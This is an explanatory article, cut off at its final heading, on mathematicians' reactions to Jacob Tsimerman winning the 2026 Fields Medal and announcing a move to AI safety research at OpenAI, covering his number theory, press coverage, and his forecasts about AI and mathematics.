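# How mathematicians reacted to Jacob Tsimerman's Fields Medal and his move to OpenAI

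## The medal and the announcement, 23 July 2026

Jacob Tsimerman is a Canadian number theorist at the University of Toronto. On 23 July 2026, in Philadelphia, he received the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Later that day he told reporters that he was going to work at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He would research AI safety there, which means trying to keep AI systems from acting in harmful or unintended ways.

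AI systems had been proving serious theorems since early in the year, and Tsimerman had been warning that they would soon do mathematics better than any human. He had just become one of the year's four Fields medallists, and now he was stepping away from mathematical research. Mathematicians argued for weeks about what his move meant. Some thought he was too unusual to generalise from, and some thought he had misunderstood what mathematics is for. Others were angry with him for joining a company or for frightening students.

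### The medal and the work behind it

The International Mathematical Union, which has more than 80 member countries, awards the medal to two to four people every four years at its International Congress of Mathematicians (ICM). Winners are chosen for outstanding work and the promise of more, according to Duong and Sumner's *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to 4 of World's Top Mathematicians* (2026). They must be under 40, a rule that goes back to 1966 according to Scientific American's *Four young mathematicians awarded the 2026 Fields Medals* (2026). Tsimerman is 38, so this was his last chance. The prize is 15,000 Canadian dollars (about US$10,600), a small sum for an award of such standing.

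The word "promise" was important in the arguments that followed, because a medallist who leaves research straight after the ceremony seems to be giving up the future work that the prize was partly meant to encourage.

Three others won with him. Yu Deng of the University of Chicago derived the Boltzmann equation, which describes a gas as a whole, from the collisions of individual hard spheres. John Pardon of Stony Brook University proved a 20-year-old conjecture that two ways of counting curves on certain shapes always agree. Hong Wang, of New York University and the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques in France, worked with Joshua Zahl to solve the three-dimensional Kakeya problem, which is about how little room a needle needs to point in every direction.

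According to the University of Toronto's award notice, *‘Nobel Prize of mathematics’*, Tsimerman won two gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly problem-solving contest for school students, the second with a perfect score in 2004. He started his degree at Toronto at 16 and finished it in two years. After a doctorate at Princeton and a fellowship at Harvard, he returned to Toronto, where he became the youngest full professor the mathematics department had ever appointed.

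The result that most news reports associated with Tsimerman is the proof of the André–Oort conjecture, a claim about coincidences. If the graph of an equation passes through one or two points with whole-number coordinates, that may be luck, but if it passes through a great many, mathematicians suspect that something in the equation forces it to. Yves André in 1989, and Frans Oort more generally in 1995, made a claim of this kind about far more elaborate spaces, in which a single point can represent a whole mathematical object. A few of the points, called "special", represent objects with unusually rich arithmetic. The conjecture is that special points fill out a region only when the region has a special geometric form. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), Tsimerman said more simply that there ought to be a geometric reason for any unexpected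 arithmetic phenomenon.

He encountered the problem as a doctoral student of Peter Sarnak. Jonathan Pila of Oxford had found a method that could prove a geometric pattern from a large supply of special points, but someone had to show that such a supply existed. A natural way to get one is to start with a single special point and apply the symmetries of the number system it belongs to, each of which carries it to another special point. Tsimerman set out to show that the collection produced this way always has at least a certain size. Combined with Pila's method, this work let him prove a hard special case of the conjecture in his dissertation. He, Pila and Ananth Shankar did not post the full proof until 2021.

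The union's citation honoured Tsimerman for "the vast extension of the scope of o-minimal techniques" in arithmetic and complex algebraic geometry. The only result it named was the proof of Griffiths' conjecture, not André–Oort. O-minimality comes from mathematical logic and makes precise the idea of a tame shape. According to a rough test in *The Fields Medals 2026* (Thomas, 2026), any straight line must meet a tame shape in finitely many points and intervals. A circle passes because a line crosses it at most twice, but the endless sine wave fails because a horizontal line can cross it infinitely often. Phillip Griffiths conjectured at the 1970 congress that certain spaces built with functions and integrals still have a hidden structure that polynomial equations can describe. Tsimerman, Benjamin Bakker and Yohan Brunebarbe proved this in 2018 by showing that the spaces are tame in the o-minimal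 sense.

Mathematicians often describe one another as closer to problem solvers, who settle definite questions, or to theory builders, who create concepts and frameworks that explain many facts at once. Most place Tsimerman nearer the problem solvers, a label that comes up constantly in the reactions, and he encourages it. He told his university that mathematics is basically puzzles. But to prove Griffiths' conjecture, he and his co-authors built a general framework that others can now use, and Sarnak told Quanta Magazine that his former student is emphatically both. The citation, which stresses extending a technique, fits Sarnak's description better than the popular one.

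### From the January call to Woit's post

Tsimerman had known about the medal for half a year. Late on a Friday in January 2026, Hiraku Nakajima, the president of the union, emailed him to ask for a time to talk, and the call came the following Monday. Tsimerman was spending the year at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and he walked in its woods to calm his nerves. In early May he posted on X for the first time, about what would happen to people who love solving problems if machines took over that part of mathematics.

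The winners' names had leaked by the week of the congress, after someone asked ChatGPT to scrape the event's website, according to Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math*. On the morning of Thursday 23 July, Quanta published Kevin Hartnett's profile of Tsimerman, which described him as losing faith in the future of his field and turning towards AI safety. The profile did not mention a job at OpenAI. The union gave out the medals at the opening ceremony, and the four winners then met the press.

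Tsimerman announced his move in reply to a reporter, but two accounts differ on what the question was. According to Scientific American, it was about AI. According to the Wall Street Journal article *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026), all four winners were asked what they planned to do next. One planned to continue with partial differential equations, one wanted to experiment with AI, and one had absolutely no idea. Tsimerman said, "I'll be starting a position at OpenAI." The two accounts may well describe the same few minutes, since another winner had just brought up AI.

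On Friday 24 July, Hartnett posted on X that his profile, published hours before the announcement, now read "like a requiem for a field". The University of Toronto held an online celebration the same day, at which Tsimerman talked about his clothes, his love of improvised theatre and his path from student to professor there. That evening Terence Tao, who won the medal in 2006 and is probably the most famous living mathematician, gave a lecture called "Mathematics in the Age of AI", which the organisers had planned as the centrepiece of the congress. Tao had prepared for a tense audience, and it was tense, because only days earlier an AI model had refuted a conjecture that many in the room had grown up believing. He spoke of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices", though he expected mathematics to come out of it healthier.

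Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, used Hartnett's phrase for the title of *Requiem for a Field?*, a post on his blog, Not Even Wrong. He published it between 24 July, the date of the Hartnett remark that opens the post, and 31 July, when the news article *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (Rieger, 2026) quoted from it.

### When he decided

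Nobody has published the date Tsimerman accepted OpenAI's offer, and there is no evidence that he planned to announce it on the day of the medal. Ample evidence shows that his interests had already moved towards AI. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper that classifies the ways AI might kill most or all of humanity. By the time of the Quanta profile he had stopped taking graduate students and was organising events to prepare mathematicians for AI. Harvard's *Jacob Tsimerman Receives 2026 Fields Medal* (2026), a notice from the mathematics department where he was once a fellow, reports him saying that his research will focus next on AI. "I've been saying this for a while," he told Scientific American later in the congress week.

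None of this establishes when he accepted the job, though. Interviewers who spoke to him before the ceremony heard his worries about AI or, in Thomas's case, a cheerful account of being stuck on some 20 problems at once. He may not have agreed to join OpenAI by then, or he may have agreed and kept it to himself.

The gap matters because winning the medal could have led Tsimerman to join OpenAI only if he made the decision after the January call, or if the decision at least depended on it. That may be what happened, but he may equally have been talking to AI companies before he knew he had won. His public statements show that his worry about AI was growing well before July, so a sudden change of heart at the ceremony is unlikely, but they don't show whether the medal influenced his decision.

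### Leave or resignation

Reporters also disagreed about what he was leaving. Rieger wrote that he was leaving the university, and Woit wrote that he was leaving research mathematics. mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026), a late-August blog post introducing a podcast interview with him, describes his decision to "leave his math professorship".

Several other reports described his departure as less final. Cohen wrote that Tsimerman was "taking a leave" from Toronto. The podcast TOE, which interviewed him ten days after the medal, described him as leaving academia temporarily. Even the Toronto Star story that Rieger linked to for Tsimerman's reasons referred to a leave in its web address. On 8 September, Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, still called him a University of Toronto professor and wrote that he "took a leave".

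The University of Toronto did not settle the question in either of its pieces on the medal. Its notice of the award doesn't mention OpenAI, and neither does its follow-up on the celebrations, *Math fans of all ages celebrate U of T prof’s historic Fields* (2026), which appeared after the news was out. Both pieces call Tsimerman a professor there. In the follow-up, a dean, Stephen Wright, praises him for "bringing the joy of that discovery to the classroom". In the earlier notice, Wright said that the medal is partly for future achievements and that he was confident Tsimerman would continue to bring distinction to the department. Wright may have known about the leave and expected him back, or he may have spoken before anyone told him.

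Tsimerman is probably on leave and has not resigned. The writers who say he is on leave are specific about it, one of them more than six weeks after the event, and nobody has reported a resignation. At the press conference, Tsimerman said he would be starting a position, which is consistent with either leave or resignation. "Leaving the university" is a loose but not false description of a professor going on leave and moving to another city. The length of his leave is not public.

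Tsimerman's first day at OpenAI is not public either. Rieger wrote on 31 July that Tsimerman would go to San Francisco in the coming weeks. Hemmadi described the leave in the past tense, which suggests that it had begun by 8 September.

Scientific American first described Tsimerman as "leaving mathematics". Cohen flatly denied this, saying that Tsimerman wants to use the formal language and proof methods of his field to study AI systems. Scientific American and Cohen mean different things by "mathematics". Tsimerman has, at least for now, put aside number theory and geometry, the work for which the union honoured him. He has stayed close to mathematicians, and by September he was also scientific director of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. The institute has an initial $10 million from the funder Coefficient Giving and plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco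 Bay Area for a semester to work alongside the people who build the most advanced models.

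## What Quanta and The New York Times reported

Kevin Hartnett built his profile for Quanta Magazine around Tsimerman's wish to win. Hartnett wrote that Tsimerman has come across plenty of beauty in mathematics but cares more about solving hard problems, and solving them before anyone else. Tsimerman told him that truth and beauty come into view from a distance, but that up close "you just want to win." The closing part of the profile, on AI, depends on this opening, because someone who does mathematics to be first has a particular reason to mind when a machine solves a problem sooner.

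### Contests, and a habit of taking stock

Tsimerman spent his first years in Kazan, Russia, then moved to Israel at 3 and to Toronto at 9. His grandfather, a physicist, gave him puzzles about bathtubs and trains. His mother, a maths teacher, gave him textbooks and told him that he didn't have to become a mathematician just because he was good at it. In seventh grade he entered the Canadian Mathematical Olympiad and got most of its five problems wrong. Afterwards he found a blackboard at the University of Toronto and worked for hours on one of the geometry questions until he solved it. Hartnett wrote that Tsimerman then practised olympiad problems for five hours a day instead of doing his homework. He won gold at the 2003 IMO in Tokyo by solving four of the six problems, and got his perfect score in Athens a year later.

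Then he retired from contests, reasoning that another one could only blemish his record. Woit later made a good deal of this episode.

According to the profile, Tsimerman spent his first eight months at Princeton reading theory and growing more anxious, until he pleaded with Sarnak for a problem. Sarnak gave him one in analytic number theory, the topic he had liked least as an undergraduate, and he solved it. By 2010, near the end of his doctorate, he knew he could do research and get a good job, and he reassessed again, asking himself, "Do I really want this?" He had tried finance through a two-month internship at the trading firm Jane Street and part-time work for another investment firm. It offered hard problems, smart colleagues and account balances that showed how well he was doing, but he still preferred research because the projects were longer and freer.

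Hartnett saw a pattern in these episodes. He wrote that after each milestone, Tsimerman has asked himself whether he wants to spend his life on mathematics and whether he is good enough, and that until now the answer has always been yes. This pattern is partly Hartnett's interpretation, because Tsimerman told him that he doubted becoming a mathematician only once, at the end of graduate school. Tsimerman didn't turn away from mathematics when he gave up contests either, since he went on to take every maths course he could at Toronto. The earlier episodes are weak evidence of what he would do after the Fields Medal, although they made his departure look natural in hindsight.

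### Two years spent pursuing the medal

For most of his career, Tsimerman tried not to think about the Fields Medal because he knew it could consume him. By his mid-30s, he had won the New Horizons in Mathematics award (2022) and the Ostrowski Prize (2023), and he was entering the last cycle in which he could win the medal. Two years before he won it, he could tell he was close and let himself "become obsessed", he told Quanta Magazine.

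He didn't work much longer hours, but he dropped the "cool little things here and there" that he had liked to pick up and focused on work he thought the prize committee would find deep and important. He said he had "sacrificed enjoyment" to try to win. One example was a number theory paper with Arul Shankar, a colleague at Toronto. Tsimerman had long wanted to finish it but had been avoiding its dense technical details. The two spent several months on the calculations and posted the paper in August 2025. It was one of 11 papers he posted over 2024 and 2025.

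This suggests a reason he might leave research soon after the medal, whether or not he had an agreement with OpenAI. He had been choosing projects with the medal committee in mind, and after it chose him he no longer needed to. This can't be the whole explanation, because he was already writing about AI as a threat to human survival in 2025, in the middle of the push.

### What the profile said about AI before the OpenAI news

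Hartnett called the last part of the profile "An AI Crossroads" and wrote there that "the future of mathematics feels more uncertain than ever". The line under the headline described Tsimerman as worried that the field was in jeopardy. This pessimism appeared in the profile before the public knew about his job at OpenAI.

In Hartnett's short history of AI in mathematics, AI was still struggling with high-school competition problems as recently as 2025, then began proving increasingly sophisticated results in early 2026. The history ends with OpenAI's disproof in May of the unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. This is the only mention of the company. The account makes AI's progress look slightly faster than it was. Leading models had nearly caught up with the world's best school contestants during 2025, according to Understanding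 AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a report from the congress published in early August.

Hartnett described three attitudes among mathematicians. Some doubt that AI is useful for serious research. Others, including Tao, imagine it as a powerful assistant. Tsimerman has become one of the best-known voices for a third, more disruptive view. He expects AI to be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years.

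The profile quotes Sarnak, Pila and Bakker on Tsimerman's gifts and on the work they did with him or watched him do. It quotes only Tsimerman on AI, which is reasonable in a profile of one man. This makes it good evidence of what he thinks, but much weaker evidence of where mathematics is going.

Hartnett wrote that Tsimerman has stopped taking graduate students, because a conventional project might prepare them for a career that won't exist. Cohen wrote in the Wall Street Journal that he had stopped taking students who weren't engaging with AI. Cohen's narrower version is probably accurate, since Tsimerman himself said he doesn't know what to do with a maths student "who's not very AI motivated".

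### Hartnett's remark

Hartnett's profile said only that this time "may be different". The announcement a few hours later showed that Tsimerman had made up his mind, and it named his new employer. After that, his retirement from contests looked like foreshadowing, and the passage about Jane Street read as an account of an earlier time when he tried industry and went back to the university. The profile's sentence about the unit distance conjecture had already mentioned OpenAI, the company he was about to join.

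Hartnett drew attention to the timing himself the next day, in the post saying that his profile "reads like a requiem for a field".

A requiem is a mass for the dead, and it is unclear from Hartnett's sentence what has died. If he meant Tsimerman's career as a research mathematician, the word is too strong for someone who is probably on leave, and "field" is an odd name for one person's career. Taken literally, the phrase refers to mathematics as a whole, but the profile's only support for that is Tsimerman's forecast. The profile better supports a reading in between, that a way of working is ending. It describes in detail a life spent on the pleasure of solving a hard problem before anyone else, and it closes with Tsimerman's worry that people who love mathematics for that reason may not want to go on. Hartnett may have meant any of these, or only the mood of the piece, since "reads like"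 describes an article's effect and doesn't commit him to a prediction.

Many mathematicians at the congress would have rejected the literal reading of "requiem". Kai Williams of Understanding AI talked to more than 20 of them in Philadelphia and was surprised by how many were optimistic about their own work, at least for the near future. Yu Deng, who won the medal alongside Tsimerman, said at the same press conference that AI would help mathematicians rather than replace them. He expected people to supply the theories and frameworks while AI filled in technical details, and he expected mathematicians to keep redefining what counts as a technical detail as AI got stronger. The mathematician and author David Bessis, however, saw no possibility of "the old way of doing mathematics surviving", but he thought something would replace it because people still want to understand the world. The profile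 best supports a reading of "requiem" close to his view.

Tsimerman's departure stood out because of his medal, but he wasn't the first mathematician to move to industry. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) had reported in April that some mathematicians were leaving academia for OpenAI, Google and start-ups such as Harmonic and Axiom Math.

Quanta continued to cover the subject. *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), a Quanta Magazine podcast episode recorded at the congress, was about what mathematicians value in doing mathematics. By October the magazine was also publishing *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI written by Konstantin Kakaes.

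### The New York Times and the Harvard notices

The New York Times ran a piece about Tsimerman in its science section on 23 July, the day he received the medal, and Woit recommended the newspaper's profiles alongside Hartnett's. The Harvard Society of Fellows' notice *Former Junior Fellow Jacob Tsimerman Awarded Fields Medal* (2026), published the same day, links to the Times piece in a statement that Tsimerman, who had until recently worked in number theory, was now changing his focus to artificial intelligence.

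Much like Hartnett's profile that morning, the notices from the Society and Harvard's mathematics department report that Tsimerman is changing subjects but don't mention his job at OpenAI. Harvard's notice adds that he wants to make sure powerful AI models don't "run amok" but gives no source for the phrase.

### How other outlets framed the timing

Reporters were already connecting the medals with AI regardless of any winner's plans, and Tsimerman's announcement linked that general worry to a particular person. Prothom Alo's *Fields medal awarded to 4 young mathematicians* opened by placing the awards "at a unique moment in the field", when AI might outpace human calculation.

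Williams called the timing "jarring" in Understanding AI. The day after the ceremony, he asked Tsimerman about his plans. Tsimerman said that since he had some publicity now, he was trying to direct people into AI safety as much as he could.

Cohen was more interested in the apparent contradiction of a man "terrified of AI" taking a job at a company that builds it. He called the decision "both shocking and not at all surprising", given how far Tsimerman had already turned towards AI. The line under Cohen's headline described AI safety as the most important problem of Tsimerman's career, which makes the job sound like a step up. The Israeli business newspaper Globes ran the article in Hebrew on 8 August under the headline *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026), which translates as "The mathematics star who fears AI but joined OpenAI".

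New Scientist's headline, *Why winner of biggest prize in maths has decided to work on AI instead*, presents the move as swapping one subject for another. Its reporter wrote more personally about the interview in a newsletter, Ultracold's *World's Best Mathematicians Discuss AI With Me*. After talking with Tsimerman for almost an hour, the reporter was struck by his candour and by "what seemed to be genuine altruism". Tsimerman said he hadn't yet found the joy in AI research that he finds in mathematics, but that the risks compelled him to change. The reporter also pointed out that talk of AI's dangers benefits the companies selling it, because it emphasises how powerful their products are.

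The newsletter describes Tsimerman as giving up work he enjoys for work he thinks is urgent. Hartnett's profile also reported his fear of AI, but it emphasized his love of winning from the first paragraph and portrayed him as a competitor who leaves when he can no longer win. Both descriptions may well be accurate, but the newsletter counts against the idea that he went to OpenAI mainly because he expected to have more fun there.

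Two other outlets gave more space to the anger. In Germany, Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik* introduced the story by saying that Tsimerman was withdrawing from mathematical research to work on AI at OpenAI and was receiving "harte Kritik" (harsh criticism) for it. On 27 August Coda Story made the subject the cover story of The Atlas, a newspaper it publishes with The Continent. The article opened with the medal, the announcement a few hours later and an insult from an unnamed mathematics professor. Its writers stressed that Tsimerman had left "at the absolute peak of his powers" and treated his departure as the point of division in the argument over AI. They also described 24 July as the day after he "joined" OpenAI, although on 23 July he had only announced that he would.

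## Tsimerman's case for leaving

Tsimerman had made most of his argument in public before he announced the job. He expects AI to overtake mathematicians within a few years, and he thinks this will take away the part of mathematics that he and many others enjoy most. He also thinks AI might kill everyone and that mathematicians could help prevent it. A person could accept either argument without the other, and only the second is a reason to work on AI safety rather than just to stop doing research.

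### The forecast

Tsimerman made his case in most detail in an interview with the Notices of the American Mathematical Society, published in 2026 before he won the medal. He said AI would at some point be strictly better than people at every aspect of mathematics, including learning it, proving things, coming up with problems and judging what is beautiful. When the interviewer asked how soon, he answered "Five years?" and added that "in two years it might already be better than us at proving stuff". He also said his uncertainty was wide.

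Tsimerman put it more flatly in Quanta Magazine's 23 July profile, saying, "I think AI will be better than mathematicians at doing math within two years." At the press conference that day, a high-school reporter asked the winners what they would tell students anxious about AI. Tsimerman gave no date, but said of the profession, "I don't think it'll exist the way it exists right now." The next day he told Understanding AI he was "quite confident" that AI would "very shortly" be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". Later that week he told Scientific American that it would be better than mathematicians at research "very shortly".

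In the Notices, he had estimated about two years for proving a given statement and about five for the rest of the job. "Doing math" in the Quanta quotation could mean either, so he had either kept his estimate for proving and dropped the "might", or cut his estimate for the whole job from five years to two within months. What he told Understanding AI fits the second reading better, because professional mathematicians do much more than prove the statements they are given. Michael Harris, a Columbia mathematician who opposes the spread of AI in mathematics, gave Scientific American a harsher version, in which a Fields medallist says "there will be no human mathematicians in four years", but Tsimerman never gave a date for the end of the profession in the interviews above.

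Later events may have strengthened his view. When he spoke to the Notices, the proofs that ChatGPT and Claude gave him were usually wrong, although they often used the right method and got him about 80% of the way. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI highlighted this detail in *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (roughly, "New Fields medallist announces the same day that he is joining OpenAI"; QbitAI, 2026). By July the models had done much better. Three days before the ceremony, Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample, found by Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1939. The counterexample was 216 characters long, short enough to check by hand. Alpöge works at Anthropic, and Tsimerman had supervised his undergraduate thesis at Harvard.

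Tsimerman also told the Notices why AI might take over mathematics sooner than other professions. Mathematics depends less on soft skills, he said, and an AI system can train itself to do it. The training would use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A model connected to Lean can attempt a proof repeatedly and find out each time whether it is valid, without a person checking it.

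This argument is good for proving but weaker for the rest of mathematics, because a model can't use Lean to judge whether a definition is fruitful or a question is worth asking. That may be why he allowed more time for those abilities.

When Kai Williams of Understanding AI told him that several mathematicians doubted AI would ever be good at theory-building, Tsimerman replied that he had heard people say AI could speak but would never do maths, and then that it could do contest maths but would never do research. He thought there was a lot of "cope" among mathematicians, who looked at what the models couldn't yet do and concluded they never would.

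Greg Burnham, who measures AI capabilities at the research group Epoch AI, made a similar complaint to Williams about people who judge AI only by the current models. But he also thought the evidence so far was consistent with AI either reaching a limit on new ideas or getting past it. The sceptics' record is a good reason to distrust anyone who says AI will "never" get past that limit, but we can't use it to predict whether doing so will take two years or twenty.

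### The exchange with Daniel Litt

Tsimerman's post on X in early May was a reply to Daniel Litt, a fellow mathematician at Toronto. They were discussing how much of mathematical research is problem-solving.

Litt thinks that solving problems is only one part of mathematics, and he repeated this view in September in an interview for the investment firm a16z, *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026). In a blog post called *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, he imagines a library that holds a proof of every theorem and has excellent guides who can find and explain the answer to any question. Litt expects that a mathematician there would be thrilled and would start asking questions at once, first about the famous conjectures and then about some private obsession, and would keep going until they understood the answers. "The job would not be done, not even close," he wrote, in a passage that Understanding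 AI quotes.

Tsimerman replied that problem-solving is nearly all of research. According to QbitAI, he wrote that he spends almost all his time on it and argued that theory builders depend on it too. He imagined giving them an oracle, a machine that could immediately determine whether any mathematical statement is true. A theory builder would propose a definition and ask the oracle a thousand questions, from whether the basic properties hold to whether some deep conjecture about the new objects is true, adjusting the definition as the answers came back. A whole line of research could begin and end within days, which he thought would be very different from modern mathematics.

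Tsimerman uses the oracle to answer those who think theory builders are safe. At present, someone who proposes a new definition may spend years solving problems about it to find out whether it is any good. If a machine takes over those problems, theory builders will still choose the definitions but lose the work that now fills most of their day.

Near the end of the post, Tsimerman wrote that he does mathematics mainly because he enjoys it and is good at it. He disagreed with mathematicians who say they work only for the sake of truth, and with those who treat this as the only noble reason to do mathematics. Mathematicians, he wrote, are people who also need money, housing, food, love, exercise and meaning of various kinds. Quanta Magazine quoted his warning that losing the pleasure of problem-solving "is not a trivial issue" and that many people might then give up mathematics.

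Tsimerman told the Notices that AI had doubled his productivity, but only in the work that comes before what he calls the fun part. It looked up technical details he kept forgetting, told him what was already known about a question and helped him see whether a type of argument made sense. The fun part comes after months of this preparation, when there is nothing left to look up and he has to think. In May he was worried about what happens when AI takes over that part as well.

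Litt's library is nearly the same as Tsimerman's oracle, except that the library also explains its answers. They draw different conclusions because Litt asks whether any work would be left, while Tsimerman asks who would want to do it. Tsimerman seems to agree with Litt that there would be work left. In July he told Scientific American that he looked forward to an era in which mathematicians could explore an endless library of AI-generated results. But someone who enjoys finding proofs would take little comfort in Litt's library, because a guide there provides them.

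Tsimerman is plainly one of these mathematicians himself, and his "many people" is only an estimate of how many there are, which is a factual question.

Litt's view of the pace of AI has since moved closer to Tsimerman's. In August he described a gloomy future for mathematics in a talk called *The End of Mathematics*. In September he wrote in the more hopeful *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) that AI systems were now resolving major open questions on their own, that he expected the trend to continue for another year, and that it would require "a radical rethinking of our profession". He hopes that universities and other institutions can still use mathematics to deepen human understanding.

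### What a proof of Zilber–Pink would do

In the May post, Tsimerman used his own research area as an example. Its researchers work on one large problem, the Zilber–Pink conjecture, and he wrote that his main field would disappear if somebody proved the conjecture's general form.

Like André–Oort, the conjecture is about coincidences. Two straight lines drawn at random through a room will almost certainly miss each other, but a line and a flat sheet will usually meet if both extend far enough. The same comparison applies to shapes of any dimension. Mathematicians call it an "unlikely intersection" when two shapes meet although their dimensions give no reason to expect it.

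The golden ratio, *t* ≈ 1.618, gives an example with ordinary numbers. It satisfies 1 + *t* = *t*² and 1 − *t* = −1/*t*, so all three numbers are powers of *t* apart from a minus sign. For most values of *t*, no such equation holds between products of whole-number powers of *t*, 1 − *t* and 1 + *t*. Some values satisfy one, but satisfying two independent equations is unusual. The triples (*t*, 1 − *t*, 1 + *t*) form a line in three-dimensional space, each pair of equations defines a curve, and a line and a curve in three dimensions normally do not meet. In 1999, Enrico Bombieri, David Masser and Umberto Zannier proved a theorem which implies that only finitely many values of *t* satisfy two independent equations.

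Zilber–Pink is a claim of the same kind about much more elaborate spaces, including those of the André–Oort conjecture. Besides special points, these spaces can contain larger "special" shapes. According to the conjecture, the unlikely intersections of any other shape with the special ones, taken together, spread across the whole shape only if it lies entirely inside a special shape smaller than the space itself. For a curve, this means there are only finitely many such intersections, with the same exception. André–Oort is the case in which the special shapes are single points, so Tsimerman, Pila and Shankar have already proved one part of Zilber–Pink.

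Tsimerman described a community of professors, postdocs and graduate students who break the conjecture into special cases, try strategies and look for analogies. If someone proved the general statement, most of this work would immediately lose its purpose, and everyone would have to find new problems. He wrote that this is disorienting, takes a lot of energy and isn't always fun.

One could reply that mathematicians have always had to do this. The 2021 proof of André–Oort settled a problem that people had pursued for decades, and the field survived because the larger conjecture was still open. Researchers also had plenty of warning, because the full proof came more than ten years after Tsimerman's dissertation.

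His example therefore depends on his forecast. A single proof of Zilber–Pink, whether by a person or a machine, would leave a few dozen or a few hundred people looking for a new problem, and most would probably find one. But if AI can prove Zilber–Pink, it may also be able to prove whatever they choose next, perhaps before they have learned the background. QbitAI made much the same point, saying that in the past only another mathematician could have ended a field like this, but now a model might do it at any time.

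### Extinction, and proofs about AI agents

Tsimerman no longer enjoyed research and had already tried finance. He chose AI safety because of a fear that he described to the Notices as separate from his worries about mathematics: "I think there's a good chance AI will lead to human extinction."

Tsimerman wrote a paper on the subject with Andrew Critch, an old friend from maths camp who runs a company called EnculturedAI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies the ways in which AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans, with examples, and presents them as possibilities that people can work to avoid. Classifying dangers can make them harder to overlook, but it can't establish how likely they are, so Tsimerman's "good chance" is a personal judgement.

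He thinks mathematicians could help by studying how systems of many AI agents behave and by proving that such systems won't act in unintended ways. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps with little human direction, and a group of agents might do things that nobody would predict from watching one alone. "The risks are super high, the stakes are super high," he told Quanta Magazine, "so we need a very high level of assurance."

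A proof would offer more assurance than a test because it covers every situation that satisfies its assumptions, not only those somebody thought to try. But the assumptions are hard to write down. Somebody has to define "unintended" precisely enough to prove something about it, and the mathematical description has to match the system that a company runs. If it doesn't, the system can still do harm even when the theorem is correct. Tsimerman has made a career of bringing tools from one area into another, which is roughly what this work would require, but he was describing a research programme and had no such proof.

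On X, the machine-learning professor Luca Ambrogioni compared the appointment to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". The comparison fits only if safety is administrative work that would waste a great mathematician's talent. Tsimerman thinks safety involves hard mathematical problems, and OpenAI seems to agree, judging by its staff. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who researches safety at OpenAI, publicly welcomed him within hours.

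Tsimerman told the Toronto Star that AI safety was the most important question of our time and that the best place for him to work on it was inside a machine-learning lab, according to Rieger. In the Notices interview, he explained at greater length that he would support a total pause in AI development but doubts that one will happen. If AI is going to advance anyway, he thinks people should stay close enough to know what it can do and learn how to live with it, because those who only push back may be left behind.

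He continued to support limits on AI after he announced the job. On 28 July he wrote on X that he was happy to see an open letter in which employees of leading AI companies called for the United States to build the means to pause or slow AI development. He also told the New Scientist reporter who writes Ultracold that every new model should face strict testing, through international agreements like past nuclear treaties. When she objected to the "doomy" way some people talk about AI, he asked whether she would say the same to someone warning about nuclear weapons.

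Tsimerman can consistently want a pause and join a company that hasn't paused if he believes the company will carry on with or without him. But his reasoning is a stronger case for a worried mathematician to work on AI than to do so at OpenAI. Some mathematicians at the congress thought he was naive to try to change the company from within.

### Grief, and the Leiden Declaration

Tsimerman gave his first podcast interview in August, to Curt Jaimungal for TOE. It began with the medal and his grief for mathematics, which he was leaving for OpenAI. That grief makes it hard to believe he had simply grown bored.

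He and Jaimungal talked about whether a proof still counts if nobody can understand it, and about the ethics of giving a small elite access to the most powerful models. They also discussed his disagreements with the Leiden Declaration, a 2026 statement by mathematicians proposing norms for the use of AI. It names values of mathematical research that its signatories want to preserve, lists threats to each, and makes recommendations to mathematicians, their organisations, policymakers and AI companies.

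His earlier statements suggest one likely source of the disagreement. Norms can settle who gets credit for a theorem and whether an author must disclose the use of AI, but they can't restore the pleasure of finding a proof for someone who knows a machine could have found it in an afternoon. Someone who expects the profession to lose its present form is also unlikely to put much faith in rules for preserving it.

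But he also told Scientific American that a future in which AI dominates mathematics offers "so much to be excited about", because people will know far more than they do now. He seems to be grieving the life he had while adding to mathematical knowledge.

### Two mathematicians who share much of the diagnosis

Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University agrees that mathematics will never be the same. He has worked with Google's AI researchers on his favourite open question, whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. In April he told Quanta Magazine that he spent about two-thirds of his time using AI, and he called this "the beginning of the new way we will do mathematics". He now opens his talks with a slide on the "five stages of AI grief", which he thinks every mathematician is going through.

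"The whole system is going to collapse," Gómez-Serrano told Scientific American at the congress. He expects fewer and different jobs in mathematics, and thinks they will go to people who adapt. "Better to do something now than wait until it's too late," he said. His forecast is close to Tsimerman's, but he advises mathematicians to change how they do mathematics, and he has stayed in research himself.

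Geordie Williamson has written papers with AI companies and counts himself among the mathematicians more excited about AI, but he was unhappy to see Tsimerman leave research. "It's sad," he told Scientific American. "It feels like a harbinger of things to come." The magazine's reporter asked people at the congress whether they would press a button that stopped AI from doing mathematics. Williamson said without hesitation that he would, because "it's all happening too fast". He had opened his talk with a quotation from Zhiwei Yun of MIT, who cares about the journey as well as the results and says that AI is destroying that journey for him.

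Williamson is less worried about jobs than Tsimerman or Gómez-Serrano. Universities pay mathematicians largely to teach, and he finds it very hard to believe that the number of teaching positions will fall significantly. If he is right, many mathematicians could keep their jobs but still lose the part of the work that Tsimerman wrote about in May.

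## Peter Woit's view that Tsimerman is a special case

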